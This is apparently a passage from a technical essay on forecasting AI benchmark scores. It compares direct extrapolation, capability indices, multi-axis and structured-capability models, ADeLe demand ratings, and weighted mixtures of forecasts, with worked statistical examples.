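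Older benchmarks of the same kind can supply the missing data. For a new test of coding agents, residuals on several established coding benchmarks can show whether a developer's models usually score higher than predicted and whether the gap is growing. If the new benchmark and two similar ones share a gap and have independent noise, averaging each model's residuals over the three lowers the smallest significant difference from 0.52 to 0.30 logits. The tasks must be similar enough to justify assuming a shared gap, because two coding benchmarks can test different things.

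The most direct solution is to run older models on the new benchmark, if they are still available and the benchmark isn't so hard that they all score near zero. The best choices are pairs of models with similar index values but different release dates. For example, Epoch AI gives o3, from April 2025, an index value of about 147, and GPT-5.4 Nano, from March 2026, a value of 146.3. If the newer model scored much higher on the benchmark, that would suggest drift, but it could also mean that small models are unusually good at this kind of task, so not every pair should match an older large model with a newer small one. Four pairs, each a year apart, would measure the yearly drift with a standard error of about 0.21 logits, compared with 0.84 for the five models above.

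## How should one forecast when a benchmark follows several dimensions?

When a check suggests that a benchmark depends on a skill the general index misses, the simplest response is to forecast from the benchmark's own past scores instead. If those scores span enough time, their trend includes progress in every skill the benchmark requires. But this trend can mislead even if every skill keeps improving steadily, because many benchmarks mix items that draw on different skills.

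### Forecasting the parts separately

Suppose that half of an invented benchmark's items ask models to read charts and the other half ask them to interpret contracts. The logit rises by 3 a year on charts and by 0.5 a year on contracts:

| | Last year | Now | Next year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 5% | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| Contracts | 6% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Total | 5.5% | 30% | 55% | 61% |
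| Direct forecast of the total | | | 76% | 96% |

The direct forecast extends the line through the last two logits of the total score. It is about 20 points too high after one year and about 35 after two, because nearly all of the past rise came from the charts half, where scores have little room left to improve. Extending each half separately and averaging the results gives the right answer. A forecaster can also use a different method for each half, such as the index for contracts and direct extrapolation for charts.

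Splitting a benchmark into parts makes each score less precise. At a score of 50%, chance alone gives an error of about 0.2 logits on 100 items and about 0.4 on 25. But much of the extra error cancels when the forecaster adds the parts together, because chance errors in different parts are independent. Parts with scores near zero are a bigger problem. A score of 4% on 25 items means that only one item was solved, which gives almost no information about the trend.

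The method also needs separate results for each part, which evaluators often don't publish. The Open LLM Leaderboard gives only one score for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and reasoning tasks, so for *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns rebuilt the scores of 4,395 models on 19 subtasks from the raw results. The subtasks differ considerably. Model size accounts for 52% of the variation in scores on a wordplay task called Ruin Names, but only 12% on a logic task called Web of Lies. Two subtasks about looking up attributes in lists rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, while the least similar pair has a correlation of 0.11.

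A forecaster still has to find a useful way to group the items. The BigCodeBench results showed that topic labels can be a poor guide to which tasks go together, and splitting a benchmark into parts that all improve at the same pace does not improve the forecast.

### An index of related benchmarks

If a benchmark has too few scores to extrapolate directly, a forecaster can still use an index, but build it only from similar benchmarks. For a new coding test, the forecaster would use the trend across other coding tests. This works only if the skill that a general index misses is common to the whole field rather than specific to the new benchmark.

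Epoch AI's domain indices are meant for comparing a model's capability in one field, such as mathematics, with its general capability. To compute them, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only the models' capabilities, using the scores from that field. Epoch AI warns that the results can't show long-term trends in different fields.

A mathematics index can miss faster progress in mathematics if it uses benchmark slopes fitted to a general index. Suppose that mathematical skill rises by 20 points a year while the general index rises by 14, and that a mathematics benchmark gains 0.15 logits per point of mathematical skill. The benchmark's logit then rises by 3 a year. Fitting it to the general index gives a slope of 3/14, or about 0.21 logits per point. Converting the scores back with that slope gives a mathematics index that rises by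 only 14 points a year instead of 20.

A forecaster can avoid this by re-estimating the difficulties and slopes from the related benchmarks alone. The target benchmark's curve then has to come from the same fit, because a slope from the general index would be on a different scale.

A narrow index has less data than a general one. Epoch AI requires at least two benchmarks in a field before it calculates a domain index, and some models with a general index value have too few scores for a domain value. A fair forecast also has to exclude the target benchmark from the index, which might leave only one benchmark.

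How much a narrow index gains depends on how much more closely related benchmarks agree. If every pair of benchmarks, including the target, has a correlation of r, the average of K other benchmarks has a correlation with the target of

r√K / √(1 + (K − 1)r).

With the medians given earlier, 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories, an index of three related benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.85 with the target, and an index of forty benchmarks from other categories would have 0.82. The narrow index is only slightly better, and it leaves out most of the data. Those medians come from Epoch AI's newsletter, but the method notes on Epoch AI's website have them reversed, with 0.68 within categories and 0.79 between them. The narrow index would then have a correlation of only 0.77, and the broad one 0.89.

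The newsletter's order is more plausible, since similar tests should agree more. But even if that order is right, a narrow index adds little for a typical benchmark, because Epoch AI found that single benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with the general index. A narrow index makes more sense for the exceptions, since the lowest correlation was only 0.46.

### An index with four axes

A multidimensional index keeps all the benchmarks and gives each model several scores. In September 2026, a group of researchers published a four-axis version of Epoch AI's index to put people and AI models on the same scale, which a single number does badly. Most people do very well on the puzzles in ARC-AGI and score near chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking can fit both results.

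Each test-taker m, whether a model or a group of people, has four abilities, θ_m1 to θ_m4. Each benchmark b has four positive loadings, a difficulty d_b and a guessing floor g_b. The expected score is

g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1θ_m1 + a_b2θ_m2 + a_b3θ_m3 + a_b4θ_m4 − d_b).

Because the formula adds the abilities together, a strength on one axis can make up for a weakness on another. On a benchmark with loadings of 1 on two axes, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, a model with abilities of 3 and −3 scores 50%, the same as a model with abilities of 0 and 0. That may be wrong for tasks that need both skills at once, such as writing code from a drawing. An attempt to fit a version in which every skill is necessary never converged. A compromise between the two versions worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

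They named the axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and other puzzles |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA and other older tests |

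The scores alone didn't determine these axes. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Many combinations of abilities and loadings fit such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs of the first version produced two different sets of axes.

The researchers therefore built two assumptions into the calculation before it used the scores. The first is a strict ordering of people, so that an expert, for example, is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis. The second is a mild expectation that each new release in a model family improves on the last, and by more if more time has passed. With the ordering alone, the runs still disagreed, but with both assumptions all ten found the same four axes. When the researchers used three axes and both assumptions, the runs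 still split ten to two.

The second assumption needs care in forecasting. If a recent model has few scores, part of its estimated improvement comes from the expectation that models improve, so a trend fitted to such estimates partly repeats that expectation. The researchers limited this problem by using mainly models with well-estimated abilities. They also left the legacy axis out of their forecasts because nobody had run its defining benchmarks on frontier models.

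The four-axis index predicts existing scores much better than a single-axis index does. The researchers tested both by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each score from all the others. They then summed the natural logarithms of the probability densities that each index gave to the actual scores. This sum, called the expected log predictive density, was about 1,000 natural-log units (nats) higher with four axes than with one, with a standard error of 33. The prior assumptions account for only about 107 nats of the difference, so most of the gain comes from the extra axes.

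This comparison favors the four axes because the table included people and the puzzles that people find easy, and a single axis was bound to do badly on those scores. A forecaster who cares only about AI models should expect a smaller gain. In Zhu's data on AI models alone, three factors predicted slightly better than a plain average with linear formulas but worse with methods that combine many decision trees, although the tree methods were less accurate overall.

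Neither result tests forecasts. When leave-one-out prediction estimates a missing score for GPT-5, it uses GPT-5's other scores and the results of later models, neither of which a forecaster would have before GPT-5's release. The researchers say they still need to fit the index to an older snapshot and check it against later releases.

Their own forecasts extend the record on each axis to estimate when it will reach various human levels. The data again allowed more than one solution. Six of the ten runs converged on one and four on another, with the same axes and an equally good fit to the scores. The second solution places the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on the agentic axis and also moves 18 older or small models.

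In the six-run solution, models reach the level of a skilled generalist on the agentic axis around August 2026 and pass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the four-run solution, they pass every human level soon after August 2026. The best models have already passed the average person on fluid intelligence in the six-run solution, but not in the four-run solution. The dates when models pass human levels differ between the solutions by a few months to years. The positions of the frontier models hardly change, so a forecast of a benchmark score should be more stable than a forecast of when AI overtakes people.

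To forecast a benchmark from such an index, one would extrapolate each of the four axes separately, then put the values into the benchmark's formula. This is hardest for a benchmark with few scores. The formula has five unknowns (four loadings and a difficulty), so it can usually fit five scores exactly, which leaves no scores to check whether the loadings are right. In practice, the forecaster has to take most of the loadings from similar benchmarks.

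The record scores on different axes may also belong to different models. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1's record in software engineering average 168.5, but Astra averages 167 across the two fields. Results on a benchmark that needs both skills should follow the best single model rather than a combination of two records.

### Separating a model's size from its capabilities

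When models of very different sizes appear in the same data, the first dimension may mostly measure size. Kearns's structured capabilities model tries to prevent this by including size in the formula. It has two steps:

capabilities = w × ln(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score = loadings × capabilities + benchmark error.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and w is a list of weights that lets size affect each capability differently. The remainder lets two models of equal size differ in their capabilities. The second step resembles the index formula with several capabilities, applied after a logit transformation that accounts for guessing. Each benchmark has its own error term, as in ordinary factor analysis.

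Separating the capabilities helps with forecasting because each can have its own relationship with model size. In Kearns's data, the first capability already improves among small models and matters for simple counting and parsing. Another appears mostly in the largest models and matters for tasks with many steps. A forecaster who expects larger models could therefore predict different gains on the two kinds of task.

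Kearns argues that including model size removes a misleading dominant factor, but the change seems to come from the logit transformation instead. The first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance in an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores and 41% in the structured model. It also accounted for 41% in a version that used the logit transformation but left out size.

To test prediction, Kearns hid one subtask at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the hidden subtask's loadings on the models with the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The table gives the mean squared error on the transformed scale:

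| Method | Average error for the top 20% | Without Temporal Sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Model size only | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). If the two methods were equally good, one or the other would do better on at least 12 of 19 subtasks more than a third of the time. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from one subtask, Temporal Sequences. Both methods did clearly better than size alone, so the results support using other benchmark scores, but they don't establish that the structured model is better than principal components.

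Kearns also left out the top 20% of models only on the hidden subtask. He used their scores on the other 18, and many of them may have been older than the models in the lower group. The test therefore shows how well the method extends to stronger models, not to later ones. Applying the method to frontier models would also require their parameter counts, which developers rarely publish. Release date could replace size, but the method would then need scores spread over time, as direct extrapolation does.

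### Rating what the tasks require

ADeLe starts from what tasks demand instead of from models' scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, defined 18 scales in advance, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale has a written guide for rating, from 0 to 5 or more, how much of that ability an item demands. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

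A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate a model's logical reasoning at level 3, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only items that demand level 3 in logical reasoning and no more than level 3 in anything else. This reduces the risk of mistaking missing knowledge for weak reasoning. They then fit an S-curve to the success rates at different levels.

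The result depends only on the model's own answers, so adding other models doesn't change it. In factor analysis, dimensions can appear or disappear depending on which models are included, which was the ADeLe Team's main objection to that method. However, the researchers have to choose the right scales. Their first version doesn't cover images or robotics, so it couldn't describe a benchmark like GeoBench.

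One model in the study, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5% of GSM8K, where a typical problem demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It solved 13.3% of the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and sometimes 5.

For formal predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict from the ratings whether a given model would solve an item. They did this for 15 models and tested it under three conditions:

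| Items to predict | Passed item ranked above failed item | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 84% | 1 point |
| Items from unseen tasks | 81% | 2 points |
| Items from unseen benchmarks | 75% | 4 points |

The middle column gives the chance that the method assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%. Calibration error is the typical gap between predicted probabilities and actual success rates. A language model trained directly on the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 79% on unseen ones, so the demand ratings seem to generalize better.

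Averaging the predicted probabilities over a benchmark's items gives a predicted score. The score for a single benchmark could be off by more than the overall calibration error of four points, because errors on different benchmarks can cancel in the overall figure.

A related method in *Beyond Scores* (2026) also predicts answers from fine-grained abilities. When predicting from one benchmark to another, it ranked successes above failures 77% to 81% of the time, but all three benchmarks tested mathematics. The paper's one-ability baseline scored 50% because it had no information about the difficulty of unseen items. Beating such a weak baseline doesn't show that using many abilities predicts better than using one ability with a good difficulty rating.

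ADeLe's main advantage for forecasting is that it needs no scores on the new benchmark. A forecaster could rate the items before any model has taken the test, or use the ratings to split the benchmark into parts. But the published tests covered predictions for models already evaluated on other items. To forecast next year's models, a forecaster would have to extrapolate trends in 18 abilities, and the data cover 15 models up to OpenAI's o1. ADeLe's first version also contains few high-quality items at level 5 or above, so it would probably measure current frontier models poorly.

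### Mixing the two routes

A forecaster who can't tell whether the second skill matters doesn't have to choose one route. Let D be the yearly rise in logits according to direct extrapolation and I the rise according to the index. The mixed forecast is

wD + (1 − w)I,

where w is the weight on direct extrapolation. Let V_D and V_I be the variances of the two forecasts, which are the squares of their standard errors, and let B be the index's bias. If direct extrapolation is unbiased and the errors are independent, the expected squared error of the mix is

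w²V_D + (1 − w)²(V_I + B²).

Increasing w raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where wV_D = (1 − w)(V_I + B²). Solving for w gives

w = (V_I + B²) / (V_D + V_I + B²).

In the earlier example of five models tested over one year, the standard errors were 0.68 for direct extrapolation and 0.37 for the index. If the index has no bias, the weight on direct extrapolation is 0.137 / (0.462 + 0.137), or about 0.23. If the index has a bias of 0.8 logits a year, that weight rises to about 0.63.

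The errors aren't really independent, because both routes use the same five scores. If the newest model had a lucky run, both lines become too steep. In the example, this shared noise gives the two errors a correlation of about 0.45. With c as their covariance (the correlation times the two standard errors), the best weight becomes

w = (V_I + B² − c) / (V_D + V_I + B² − 2c).

The table shows how this changes the weights and how large each forecast's typical error would be, in logits a year. Direct extrapolation alone has an error of 0.68 in every row.

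| Bias of the index | Weight on direct, independent errors | Weight on direct, correlated errors | Error, index alone | Error, best mix | Error, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

(The last two columns allow for the correlation.)

If the index is unbiased, adding the direct forecast to the index-based one barely helps, because it mostly adds noise. Combining the two helps most when they are about equally accurate. For example, when the index has a bias of 0.58, each forecast alone has an error of nearly 0.7, and combining them reduces it to 0.54. Combining them doesn't protect against errors that push both forecasts in the same direction, such as those caused by faulty benchmark items that cap the score or by a sudden change in the pace of AI progress.

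B is hard to choose. The gap between the two forecasts is a poor estimate of it, because with five models that gap is typically about 0.6 logits a year even if the index has no bias. Using 0.6 in the first formula would then give direct extrapolation about half the weight, when it should get very little. Measuring B well requires the same data that would make direct extrapolation precise, so a forecaster who could measure B would have less need of the index.

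Older benchmarks of the same kind can at least guide the judgement. Suppose three of them drifted away from the index by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.5 logits a year. The formula uses the average of the squared drifts, which is 0.23, so drifts in opposite directions don't cancel. This gives a typical bias of 0.48 and a weight of about 0.44 on direct extrapolation, or 0.42 with correlated errors. The true bias is probably somewhat lower, because noise inflates the measured drifts. If all three had drifted upward, the forecaster should first raise the index forecast by the average drift and use B only for the remaining uncertainty.

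A poor guess at B adds limited error. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives an error between 0.45 and 0.61 across the table, while using the index alone gives one between 0.37 and 0.88. A forecaster with five scores and good reason to trust the index should still rely mostly on it, but one who suspects that the benchmark depends on a second skill and can't estimate its effect could reasonably give the two forecasts equal weight.
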